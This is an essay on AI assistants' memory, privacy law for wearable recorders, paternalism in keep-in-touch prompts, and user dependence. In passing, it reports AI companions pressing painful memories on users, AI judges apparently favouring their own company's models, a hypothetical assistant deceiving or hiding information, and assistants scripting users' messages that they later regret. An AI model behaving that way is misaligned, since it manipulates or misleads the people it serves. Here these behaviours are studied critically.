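An assistant can also bring up the wrong thing when only its user is listening. Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions for *Before Bringing It Up*. AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. After six exploratory interviews, the researchers asked the other eight people about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or raised it unprompted.

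One person was happily singing karaoke when their AI companion asked "are you okay?" because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another tried to change the subject, but the AI kept returning to a painful experience. A third had started a new conversation for a new task and didn't want an earlier personal problem brought into it. This person also found that the AI had put their academic details into material about somebody else.

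They didn't want companions to forget everything, though. Some were annoyed at having to repeat themselves. One liked being asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet, because the question continued a shared activity without the companion announcing that it remembered. They also wanted different controls. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it kept.

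Guo, He and Quan turned these complaints into a set of instructions called Reconsider. For each remembered fact, the model checks:

1. whether it is still true and about the right person
2. whether the user has allowed this use of it
3. whether the answer would be worse without it
4. whether there is a reason to use it now
5. whether it supports the conclusion the model wants to draw

The model then ignores the fact, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks first without revealing it. If the host wanted music for Saturday, an assistant following these rules could leave out songs about dead fathers without mentioning the funeral.

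To test the instructions, the researchers wrote 80 situations and had five models answer each one with Reconsider and, separately, with a few basic rules. In one, a user wanted to celebrate after an exam. With the basic rules, DeepSeek's model brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about failing by suggesting the user put them aside. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal or a film. But the instructions could also make a model hold back too much. When a user was losing sleep over "that thing", Grok didn't name either of the two problems it had information about, although naming them would have helped the user explain.

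Two AI judges compared the answers. GPT-6 Pro preferred Reconsider in 36.5% of pairs and the basic rules in 21.3%, while Claude Fable 5.1 preferred Reconsider in 50.8% and the basic rules in 28.0%. The rest were ties. Reconsider's advantage was unclear for answers written by the GPT and Claude models. In a follow-up with two of the models, the researchers removed Reconsider's rules about memory but kept its general advice on conversation. The full version beat this shorter one by only 5.6 and 7.5 percentage points, so much of the benefit may come from the general advice.

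The interviews are more convincing than this test. No people compared the answers, and the two AI judges often disagreed, with each seeming to favour its own company's models. The researchers also based the test situations on the same interviews that had shaped the instructions.

Even the interviews are limited evidence about assistants that track commitments. Eight people are too few to show how common a complaint is, and most of them used AI companions for role-play or emotional company. An assistant that tracks commitments sometimes has to raise things its user would rather not think about, such as a difficult call to a bereaved friend. If the user finds the reminders upsetting and tells it to stop mentioning the death, the friend may not get the call.

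### When people disagree about what is private

The main objection to all these tests is that no single set of norms exists for a model to learn. One family might mention the bereavement in the invitation so that everyone can be kind, while another would find that shocking. People with allergies also differ in whether they tell the whole table or only the cook.

The 599 people who marked messages for Tamber and colleagues sometimes disagreed. Two people marking the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked information. They agreed 76% of the time on whether it omitted anything, but that was barely better than chance because few messages were marked as having omissions. The participants lived in more than 20 countries but all spoke fluent English, so they don't represent everyone who might use an assistant.

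To avoid disputed cases, CIMemories scores a fact only if GPT-5 judges it the same way in three roles. The roles come from old surveys of attitudes to privacy: a person who distrusts organisations, one who weighs risks and benefits, and one who rarely worries. This should remove most of the cultural disputes, but the three roles may share blind spots because the same model played them all.

Guo, Chen and colleagues used three similar characters and also required that a privacy law or policy forbid the disclosure. A human annotator checked a sample and agreed with 94% of the labels for protected facts. But the annotator thought hotel staff could reasonably hear about some of a guest's preferences, because this would help them give better service. A dinner host could give the same reason for hearing about a guest's food preferences.

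Tamber and colleagues kept the disagreements and showed people's comments to the AI judges. This raised the judges' agreement with each other about leaks from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that averaging people's views can hide legitimate differences. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025), which surveyed 677 people and tested 13 models, also found that capturing a general view of privacy can be very different from representing what individuals think.

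The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt good scores than bad ones. Hardly any family would want a divorce case number in a message to the personnel department, so a model that includes one has failed by almost anyone's standards. But a model that avoids all such mistakes may still misjudge what Anna wants.

For a dinner, the host can often ask Anna who may be told. The assistant could then store her answer with the fact, for example as "no peanuts; tell anyone who cooks, but not the group". *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes attaching such permissions to stored memories. The assistant would then follow Anna's rule instead of guessing what guests generally prefer.

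## Listening pendants and the law on people who never agreed to be remembered

Anna can set rules for her allergy only if she knows the host's assistant has stored it. If she mentioned it over a meal, she probably doesn't expect software to have stored it. But people make many promises aloud, and an assistant that reads only email and calendars will miss them, so several companies sell small wearable microphones that can listen for most of the day. The wearer has agreed to this, but the friends, waiters and bus passengers within earshot usually haven't.

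### What Bee and Limitless record

Bee, which Amazon bought in July 2025, has no screen, and people wear it on the wrist or clip it to their clothes. It turns speech into reminders in four steps:

1. The wearer presses a button, and a green light shows that the device is listening.
2. Software converts speech to text as people talk. Amazon says it never stores the audio.
3. Bee writes a summary and keeps it, along with the transcript, until the wearer deletes them.
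4. It suggests tasks. If the wearer has connected an email account and a calendar, it can also draft a message or create an invitation.

Amazon gives "What commitments have I made that I've lost track of?" as an example of a question customers ask Bee. The device could help with a promise like the clinic drive if the host made it by saying "Of course!" over the garden fence.

Discarding the audio keeps guests' voices out of the archive, but nobody can check the transcript against the recording later. If Anna says she can't eat peanuts and Bee transcribes "can't" as "can", the user can't replay the conversation to find the mistake.

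Limitless made a similar pendant that records conversations and produces transcripts and searchable summaries, according to TechInformed's *Meta acquires Limitless, pendant users moved to free unlimited plan* (2025). Meta announced its purchase of the company on 5 December 2025. Siroker (2025), in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, told customers that sales would stop but support would continue throughout 2026. Limitless also closed the service in seven markets, including the European Union and the United Kingdom. Users there had two weeks to download their data before the company deleted their accounts.

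Owners elsewhere had to accept a new privacy policy to keep using the pendant. Their friends had no such choice, and many probably don't know that a company owned by Meta may now hold their conversations.

In October 2026 Amazon launched the $75 Bee Frontier, a wearable, and announced the $100 Bee Eclipse, which attaches to the back of a phone. Rao (2026), in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, reports that the Frontier can switch off its microphone after a set period without sound. Both devices use what Amazon calls Bee Private Compute, which is supposed to prevent anyone else, including Amazon, from seeing the wearer's data.

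Buyers get 14 days of memory and summaries free and can subscribe for more at $11.99 a month. Two weeks barely covers one round of the clinic drive and is far too short for a book promised in March. Amazon is therefore charging for longer memory, which helps the host but also keeps guests' information longer. Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026) adds that Bee can recommend purchases, so Amazon has the same reason as Meta to suggest a present when a phone call would be better.

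Meta began selling its own device, the $299 Muse Charm, in December 2026. Owners press a button to talk to Muse or have it take notes in a meeting. Meta advertises it with the example of a reminder to leave for a friend's 30th birthday and bring the cake. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026), Meta hasn't said how long it keeps the audio from meetings.

### Useful reminders and invented ones

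Victoria Song of The Verge tested the first Bee for a month, and her review, reposted as Digitpatrox's *Bee review*, is the most detailed account of its mistakes. After one day of meetings, a dinner and a bus ride, Bee suggested five tasks, and only one was useful. Another was to check urgently on a patient in Louisiana. Song has no patients, but Bee may have picked up someone else's conversation on the bus.

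Bee also treated entertainment as real life. When Song watched an episode of *Abbott Elementary*, a sitcom about teachers in Philadelphia, Bee suggested that she follow news of a transport strike that might affect her students. It inferred from a Kendrick Lamar song that she knew someone called Kendra Montesha. Television characters often make promises, and a device with this weakness could add those promises to the host's list.

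By Horvitz's formula, a list with one useful reminder in five is worth having only if a useful reminder helps the user more than four times as much as a useless one hinders them. The hindrance can be large, since the user might need some time to work out where a reminder about a stranger's patient came from.

In *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*, Al-Sibai considers Bee's inability to tell speakers apart one of its biggest failures. At a dinner for six, it could record Anna's allergy as somebody else's. Bee also missed a sensitive conversation between Song and a friend because they texted rather than spoke.

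Later reviews suggest that Bee has improved. The reviewer in *I tried Amazon's Bee wearable* (2026) left it running while friends watched *Reservoir Dogs*, and Bee correctly labelled the result as an analysis of a Tarantino film. However, it still left gaps in the transcript of a business call. In October, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Bee Here Now* that he was astonished at how good it was. Bee had identified his family members, their names and eventually what they wanted, although he had never registered their voices. When a hotel charged him for a drink he hadn't ordered, Bee's summary of his conversation with the bartender supported his memory.

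These are individual impressions, and none of the reviewers counted the promises that Bee missed. Better software doesn't reduce the problem for bystanders, because a device that correctly works out what a wearer's sister wants holds more information about her than one that mistakes her for a sitcom character.

### How bystanders find out

According to TeckNexus, Bee's privacy policy in 2025 said that the device recorded only people who had given verbal consent. Yet Song, who thought she had disconnected the device, found transcripts of a private conversation that a photographer had while taking pictures of it. Song apologised, but the photographer had had no chance to object.

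A device designed to exclude anyone who hadn't agreed would still have to process their speech to recognise whose voice it was. Discarding the words immediately would be a real improvement, but bystanders would have to trust the device to do so.

The light isn't a reliable warning either. When Song tested Bee, it showed a red light while muted, which confused a table of journalists who took red to mean recording. The current green light makes more sense, but people have to notice it and know what it means. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested the lights that show when a laptop's camera is on. Only 45% of participants noticed the light while working on the computer, and 5% noticed it while doing a task on paper in front of it. Guests who are eating and talking are probably more like the participants working on paper.

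Asking people works better, but it can be awkward. Song often muted Bee because that was easier than explaining the device and asking for consent. Most of her friends didn't mind it, though she suspected they might if they read the summaries. Her spouse hated it and called it "not useful enough given how much it violates my privacy."

*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), by Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, reports interviews with 31 people in cafés where someone was wearing a device that looked like camera glasses. Most were indifferent or negative about the device. How acceptable they found recording depended on what they were doing, and they were interested in being asked first. The study covered strangers and cameras. Friends at a dinner have more reason to trust the person wearing a pendant, but they say more private things, and refusing consent might make them feel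 rude.

### The parish website and the home camera

European data protection law doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity." Without this household exemption, anyone who wrote down a friend's birthday could have some of the same legal duties as a bank. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept the exemption when it replaced a 1995 directive in 2018. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union show where the exemption ends.

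The first, *Lindqvist* (2003), concerned Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for confirmation in a Swedish parish. In 1998 she made web pages at home to give them information. The pages also described 18 of her colleagues, mostly with light humor, and included details such as their hobbies, family circumstances and phone numbers. She also wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Lindqvist hadn't asked her colleagues first, and she took the pages down when she learned that some of them objected.

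The court held that data protection law applied even though she had no commercial purpose, because publishing information online for an indefinite number of people isn't part of private or family life. It also held that the remark about the foot was health data, which the law protects more strictly.

In *Ryneš* (2014), František Ryneš had mounted a camera under the roof of his house in the Czech Republic after someone repeatedly broke its windows. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. Only he had access to the recordings, and he gave them to the police after another attack. One of the suspects challenged the filming. The court held that the exemption didn't apply, even though nobody had published the recordings, because the camera covered public space and pointed outwards from his private property.

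Falling outside the exemption gives a person legal duties, but it didn't automatically make Ryneš's camera illegal. The court noted that the law allowed his interest in protecting his property, family and health to count in his favour.

### What this means for the host

Neither case involved an AI assistant, but together they give a fairly clear idea of the host's position.

| What the host does | Does the exemption apply? | Reason |
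|---|---|---|
| Saves "Anna: no peanuts" on a phone | Almost certainly | The GDPR's preamble gives address lists and correspondence as examples of household activity |
| Emails the caterer about the allergy | Almost certainly | It is a message to one recipient about a private dinner |
| Posts on a public page that Anna's allergy rules out satay | No | Anyone can read it, as in *Lindqvist* |
| Wears Bee at the dinner table | Probably | The device is in a private home, though the guests may not know about it |
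| Wears Bee on the bus | Probably not | It picks up strangers in a public place, much as the camera did in *Ryneš* |

The last two rows are uncertain because a pendant moves with its wearer, unlike a camera fixed under a roof. A court could treat a chat with a friend in a café as personal even though it happens in public. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court case about a neighbour's security cameras and Ring doorbell, an English judge was particularly critical of the sound recording, finding that the devices could pick up conversations from much further away than their purpose justified.

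If the exemption applies, Anna has no claim against the host under data protection law, and the GDPR doesn't give her a right to see what the host wrote about her. She can still complain, stop confiding in the host or stop visiting.

If it doesn't apply, the host needs a legal basis for keeping Anna's information. Someone who records ordinary remarks may be able to rely on a legitimate interest, as Ryneš could. That isn't enough for data about health or religious belief, which the GDPR bans using unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The obvious exception here is Anna's explicit consent. Another covers saving someone's life, but only if that person is unable to consent, so it wouldn't cover a host planning a menu.

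If an injured foot counts as health data, so does a peanut allergy. The religious guest's diet is harder to classify, because "no pork, no wine" doesn't mention a religion. But in a 2022 ruling about a Lithuanian anti-corruption register, the Court of Justice held that the stricter rules also cover information that indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as a partner's name, which in that case could reveal a person's sexual orientation. So the diet would probably count as religious data, especially if an assistant used it to infer the guest's faith.

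### What this means for the company

The household exemption protects the host, but not Amazon or Meta. The GDPR's preamble says that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for household activities. The law can therefore regulate how the company handles an entry about Anna even when the host is exempt for the same entry.

The company's legal duties to Anna depend on its role. A "processor" handles data on someone else's instructions, while a "controller" decides why and how to use it. A company that only stores a document can argue that it is a processor. That argument is weaker if the company's assistant selects Anna's remark about satay to save without being told to, and weaker still if the company uses the conversation to train its models.

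A controller normally has to tell people when it gets their data from somebody else, usually within a month. It also has to answer their requests to see or delete the data. The company can't easily do either for the host's guests, since it may know only that someone called Anna can't eat peanuts. The law excuses it from notifying people if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Consent is a bigger obstacle because the host can't give explicit consent for Anna by accepting the company's terms.

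Email providers have stored messages about friends' illnesses for decades without asking the friends, and they can argue that they only carry what people write. An assistant that turns a joke about satay into a separate entry reading "Anna: severe peanut allergy" does more than carry a message, and courts may treat it differently.

Good security can also make Anna's rights harder to use. If Amazon really can't read what Bee stores, it can't search for her name when she asks what it knows about her. Under the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify someone doesn't have to answer such a request unless that person supplies enough information to identify them. Anna is probably still better off with a company that can't read her information than with one that can read it and send her a copy.

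If Anna had the company delete the record of her peanut allergy, the host would also lose the warning. She would do better to ask the host to delete it, because the host can agree to remember the allergy without Bee.

### Recording a conversation in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so laws on recording matter more. Federal law lets a person record a conversation if they take part in it or a participant has agreed, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Most states follow this rule, called one-party consent. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup* counts eleven states that require everyone's consent, including California, Florida and Massachusetts. Counts differ because some states have separate rules for phone calls and face-to-face conversations.

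| Conversation | One-party state | California |
|---|---|---|
| The host and Anna talk while the host knowingly wears Bee | Legal, because the host agreed | Needs Anna's consent if she can reasonably expect that nobody is recording |
| Two guests talk in the kitchen while the host has left Bee on the counter to listen | Illegal, because neither guest agreed | Illegal for the same reason |
| Strangers talk loudly on a bus | Probably legal, because they can expect others to hear them | Probably legal for the same reason |

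The second row is easy to forget. One-party consent requires the consent of someone in the conversation, so a device's owner who has left the room can't provide it. Song's Bee transcribed the photographer's conversation when Song wasn't part of it, but the federal law covers only intentional interception, and Song thought the device was disconnected.

Bee's policy of not keeping audio doesn't remove the problem, because under the federal law someone intercepts a conversation by using a device to acquire its contents, even if they discard the sound afterwards. When people travel or call across state lines, another state's rule may also apply. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to calls that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia with Californian customers.

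In California, people can sue for $5,000 per violation if someone illegally records their confidential conversation. A dinner host wearing a Bee listening device can avoid this by asking "I've got Bee on, is that all right?" before the meal and switching it off if anyone objects. Guests who keep talking after a clear announcement have generally consented, but anyone who arrives late needs to hear it too.

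California's general privacy law helps Anna less with what the assistant stores. It lets residents ask larger companies to delete personal information that the companies collected from them. If Bee picked up Anna describing her allergy, she can argue that Amazon collected that information from her. She can't argue this if the host typed it in, because Amazon then collected it from the host.

### Lawsuits over AI note-takers

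Software that joins online meetings and summarizes them raises the same questions, and people who never signed up for it have begun to sue its makers. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in California in August 2025, Justin Brewer alleged that Otter's note-taker had recorded a meeting he attended although he had no account with the company, and that Otter used such conversations to train its software. He also alleged that Otter in effect left it to its customers to get everyone else's permission.

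Such cases depend partly on whether the company counts as a separate listener. When someone tapes their own conversation, the tape recorder's manufacturer isn't eavesdropping, but an online service can do more with what it receives. In February 2025, in *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in California allowed a case about Google's call-centre software to continue because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. Under this test, Bee is more like a tape recorder if Bee Private Compute works as Amazon describes and Amazon can't use the conversations.

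Identifying speakers creates a further legal risk. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before they collect a voiceprint, a measurement of a person's voice that can identify them. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in December 2025, a woman alleged that the Fireflies note-taker had collected her voiceprint without this permission at a meeting she attended. The maker of a device that recognises returning friends by their voices could face the same complaint. Such a device would be less likely to attribute Anna's allergy to the wrong guest, but its maker might need her written permission first.

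### When courts can demand the record

An assistant's memory can help the person it concerns at its user's expense. Suppose the host serves satay anyway and Anna ends up in hospital. If she sues, her lawyer might ask for the assistant's records. They could show that it had stored her allergy since spring and that the host dismissed a reminder it sent at four o'clock on Saturday.

In an American civil case, each side can request relevant records that the other side controls, if the request is proportionate to the dispute. Asking the user usually makes more sense than asking the company. The user can often export the data, so transcripts can end up in court even if Amazon can't read them. Police can go to the company with a warrant. In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to hand over any recordings an Echo speaker had made around the time of two killings.

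A lawsuit can also force a company to keep conversations, even when the dispute has nothing to do with its users. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how the chatbot reproduced articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output data that it would otherwise delete, including data users had asked it to delete. The order covered most consumer accounts. A host who in June 2025 deleted a chat about a guest's bereavement would have had no control over whether OpenAI kept it.

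OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but Wang then ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search this sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order. He found that she had properly considered privacy, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and the restrictions on who could read it.

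Stein also distinguished the conversations from secretly wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. That is reasonable for users, but it doesn't apply to a guest whose illness the host described, and even less to someone a pendant overheard. Even with names removed, a conversation may still identify a friend if it mentions her job, her street and the month her father died.

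Two rulings from February 2026 concern users' own conversations with AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that lawyer-client privilege didn't cover documents a fraud defendant had made with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose data to the authorities. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself because she had prepared it for her lawsuit. He regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so using it wasn't like showing her notes to the other side.

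The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look, since Warner was doing her own legal work and Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked him to do any. Neither decision would help the host much, because a list of friends' diets isn't legal advice or trial preparation. The host would have to argue instead that a request was irrelevant or too broad.

Users are free to delete most conversations before a dispute arises. Song deleted the transcript of a fight with a cousin because rereading it kept her angry. But someone who expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records and can be penalized for deleting them. If a family quarrel led to a lawsuit over an inheritance, the cousin might want that transcript, including anything Bee had misheard.

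### The address book

One objection is that people have always kept notes about their friends. They write birthdays in address books and record illnesses and quarrels in diaries, and a host might keep a card index of what guests can't eat. Nobody asks for Anna's consent before writing "no peanuts" on a card, and requiring it would be absurd. European law has a household exemption for much the same reason.

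Courts could demand diaries too, so legal access to private notes isn't new. Bob Packwood, a US senator accused of sexual misconduct, had dictated thousands of pages of diaries, and in 1994 a federal judge enforced the Senate ethics committee's subpoena for them.

The reply is mostly right for a short list that the host typed. The main difference is that a company also has a copy. The company may be able to read the list, and it could lose it in a breach or sell itself to another company, as Limitless did. If Anna's friends all use the same assistant, the company may also have six accounts of her health, which no single friend could combine.

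The comparison with a diary works less well for a device that listens all day. A diarist writes down what they noticed and thought worth keeping. Bee also keeps what the wearer ignored, such as a stranger's conversation on the bus, and makes it searchable. It can answer questions that would take a diarist days of reading, such as how often a friend has mentioned money this year. The friend might be comfortable with the wearer remembering each remark, but not with the wearer having that total.

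Bee's Voice Notes feature is an option between the card index and the all-day microphone. It lets the wearer press the button and dictate a thought. After Anna leaves, the host could say "Anna, no peanuts" or "return the book on Saturday" and record nobody else. This would miss promises the host didn't notice making, so a host who often makes them would still have a reason to ask guests for permission to record.

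## Prompts to keep in touch: when help becomes paternalism

Bee looks for promises people have made. Some assistants also prompt people to make calls they never promised to make. Vellum's *Stay in touch without thinking about it* advertises an assistant that tells its user, "You have not called your mom in 12 days," and offers to set aside 15 minutes for a call that afternoon.

### What a call history leaves out

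Vellum's assistant reads the call history on the user's Mac, works out whom the user calls regularly, and looks for gaps in those calls. The user only has to turn on one permission, Full Disk Access. That permission also lets an app read the user's email and messages, which is more access than it needs to count calls.

Many people would welcome the prompt. Someone who means to call every week but loses track during a busy month would probably rather be reminded on day 12 than on day 40. But the prompt uses calls to measure closeness, and the call history shows a gap even if the mother spent last weekend at the user's house or the two of them text every morning.

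The prompt also implies that the user forgot to call, when the mother may be travelling or the two may have agreed to leave each other alone for a while after a quarrel. She may also have died. The call history would still show regular calls followed by none, and unless the assistant knew about the death from another source, it could offer to clear 15 minutes after lunch for the user to call her.

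Finally, it relies on the assumption that more contact is better. Suppose a woman has stopped calling her father after years of cruelty. She used to call every Sunday, so her call history looks like that of a daughter who forgot. By prompting her to call, the assistant questions a decision that may have taken her years, and it might do so between meetings at work. Her father might welcome a call, but that doesn't oblige her to make one.

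Vellum says its assistant brings up gaps "before you even notice the drift". *The Intercepted Self* (2025) gives a reason to be wary of this. It argues that generative AI increasingly intercepts people's initiatives by anticipating them. People often call someone because they miss them. If a prompt always arrives on day 12, the user never makes the call they would have made for that reason on day 13. This is a loss, but a small one for a user who would otherwise have waited two months.

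Users of another product, Vext's Theron, name the people they don't want to drift away from. Theron then sends the users "gentle reach-out nudges" and drafts messages for them. It won't prompt the daughter to contact her estranged father unless she puts him on the list. Vext also promises that staying close "takes no effort", but the experiments on AI-written messages suggest that effort is much of what friends value.

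### Which prompts are paternalistic

A user who resents such a prompt might call it paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit that person. The table applies these three conditions to four prompts about calling a mother.

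| Prompt | Interferes? | Without consent? | Only for the user's good? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder the user set for Sundays | No | No | Possibly | No |
| "You usually call every week, and it's been 12 days" | No | Depends on whether the user chose the feature | Possibly | No |
| "A good son would call today" | Only if it deceives or pressures him | Yes, unless he asked for such advice | Not if it is for his mother's sake | Usually not |
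| The same prompt every hour until the user calls | Yes, if the user can't stop it | Yes, unless the user asked for it | Not if it serves the mother or the company | Sometimes |

Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threats of force, lies, and withholding information that someone has a right to. He doesn't think a warning on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. A true reminder that the user can dismiss is similar, so Vellum's prompt isn't paternalistic by his definition, though it can still be cruel to the estranged daughter who receives it.

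Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects how people pursue their own goals, from strong paternalism, which overrides the goals themselves. The second prompt, based on habit, at least tries to serve a goal the user seems to have, but the third, about what good sons do, appeals to a standard the user may reject.

Still, expressing an opinion doesn't take away anyone's choice. An aunt who says "you should call your mother" is annoying, but her nephew can ignore her. But an assistant that said "your mother is lonely" when it knew only that he hadn't called would be deceiving him, and deceiving people for their own good is a standard example of paternalism.

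Repetition can also turn a reminder into interference. A single prompt leaves the user free to choose, but if prompts arrive every hour until the user makes the call, choosing not to call means being interrupted repeatedly. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition than Dworkin's. It includes interference with a person's decision-making and covers acts that are indifferent to the person's values as well as acts without consent. Under that definition, the hourly prompts are easier to classify as paternalistic.

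Consent can make even hourly prompts acceptable. People who know they put off difficult calls might ask an assistant to keep nagging them, much as heavy sleepers put an alarm clock across the room.

Whether repeated prompts are paternalistic also depends on the motive. A company that repeats prompts to bring people back to its app is pestering them for profit, which may be worse than paternalism but isn't the same thing. Repeated warnings that the host's menu contains peanuts aren't paternalistic either, because they protect Anna, not the host. They are therefore easier to justify repeating after the host has dismissed one.

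An assistant could be more clearly paternalistic by hiding something from the user than by prompting him. Suppose it hid an angry email from his mother because reading it would upset him. This would meet all three conditions for paternalism, since the assistant would be withholding information he has a right to, without his consent and for his own good. He would also be much less likely to notice a hidden email than a prompt.

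### Nudges that adapt to one person

Even if most prompts aren't paternalistic, they may influence people in ways those people would object to. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call some such influences "nudges". A nudge predictably affects what people do by changing how they encounter their options, without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. For example, a school cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges every student in the same way. Sunstein also counts reminders as nudges.

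An assistant can adapt its nudges to one person, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung named the "hypernudge". *Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) argues that informed consent doesn't settle whether such techniques are legitimate.

Prompts to call a parent show why consent may not be enough. An assistant might find that a man ignores prompts at lunch but calls his mother if a prompt on Sunday evening mentions her age. Every prompt might be true and easy to dismiss, but he sees only the prompts, not the months of trial and error through which the assistant learned what makes him feel guilty. When he agreed to reminders, neither he nor the company knew what the assistant would learn.

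Danaher, one of the philosophers who recommended cautious openness to relationship apps, thinks critics exaggerate such threats. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), he argues that hypernudges differ from ordinary nudges only in degree. He also argues that nobody's preferences are entirely their own, and that for centuries the Church controlled people's choices far more than an app does. He adds that personalised prompts often serve preferences the user has expressed, and that users can veto the assistant's influence because nobody is a better judge than they are of whether a choice has made them happy.

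The comparison with the Church is less reassuring than it sounds, because a priest who tells a whole congregation to honour their parents doesn't know which sentence made one man call home last week, and an assistant might. Danaher takes some risks seriously, including companies' commercial motives and prompts that make people feel guilty, and he thinks the law has to deal with some of them. His argument about the veto is stronger than the Church comparison, but it requires users to notice when an assistant is influencing them badly.

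Danaher also considers whether assistance weakens people's abilities. He describes an experiment by van Nimwegen and colleagues in which people had to get missionaries across a river without cannibals eating them. One group's software showed which moves the rules allowed. That group was faster at first, but the group without this help eventually solved the puzzle more efficiently and with fewer wrong moves, and remembered the solution better eight months later.

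The puzzle is very different from family life, and Danaher doesn't think losing an ability is always bad. His bank now tracks his spending, a task he found boring and did badly, and he saves more money as a result. He advises people to keep up an ability if they value using it for its own sake or might have to manage without the assistant. Noticing that a mother has sounded tired lately probably meets that standard, though remembering her phone number doesn't for most people. A prompt that counts days gives the user no practice at noticing how she sounds.

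Danaher's best argument for assistants is that they could help people with too little time or money. He cites research by Mullainathan and Shafir suggesting that such shortages take up so much of people's attention that they think less well about everything else. Someone with two jobs and a sick child may care about her mother as much as anyone does and still not notice that three weeks have passed since they last spoke, so a prompt could help her a lot.

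*How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, develops this into a general defence. It argues that autonomy in practice requires tools for acting on one's choices as well as freedom from influence. A son who wants to call his mother but keeps forgetting is no freer if his phone doesn't remind him. The paper also argues that constant requests for permission reduce autonomy by making tools tiresome to use. Some of its evidence comes from the 2000s, when activists called the radio tags in shop goods "spy chips". The most dramatic predictions mostly didn't come true, and people now use similar technology in hotel keys and contactless cards.

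But in many of ITIF's examples the user supplied the goal, as when a navigation app suggests a route to a destination the driver chose. Vellum's assistant, in effect, suggests the goal as well as the way to reach it.

ITIF also supports user control and agrees that manipulation deserves scrutiny, so it disagrees with Yeung less than it might seem. It wants the law to respond to demonstrable harm and to leave memory and personalisation alone. That works for fraud, where a victim can show that money is missing. It would do little for the estranged daughter, who has a miserable afternoon after a prompt about her father but couldn't show a harm that a regulator would recognise.

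Much of this debate was still speculative in April 2024, when Gabriel and colleagues, a group of 57 authors led by Google DeepMind, published a paper on the ethics of AI assistants. According to beSpacific's *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, they expected assistants to have "a profound impact on our individual and collective lives" and speculated about the risks of products that companies still wanted to build. Researchers can now study how people use AI.

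### Signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of how people hand their judgment to an assistant comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and write summaries of groups of similar ones. One model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

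- The user may come to believe something false.
- The user may adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own.
- The user may let Claude decide or script actions that ought to express the user's values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Personal relationships were also the most common subject when users let Claude decide or script what they did.

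Some of these users asked Claude for every message they sent to a romantic interest. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and the users came back for the next step. About one in 5,600 of all conversations (0.018%) showed signs that someone had actually acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it, typically with remarks like "It wasn't me".

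The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. However, the 8% measures risk, not harm, and the ratings are rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the two ratings could still have differed often.

The study also tests Danaher's argument about the veto. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average when there was a moderate or severe risk. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, and many of these users said they regretted it. So people can judge the assistant's influence, but some do so only after they have sent the message. A company that trained its assistant on immediate approval could make this problem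 worse.

The risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Newer models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started rating conversations.

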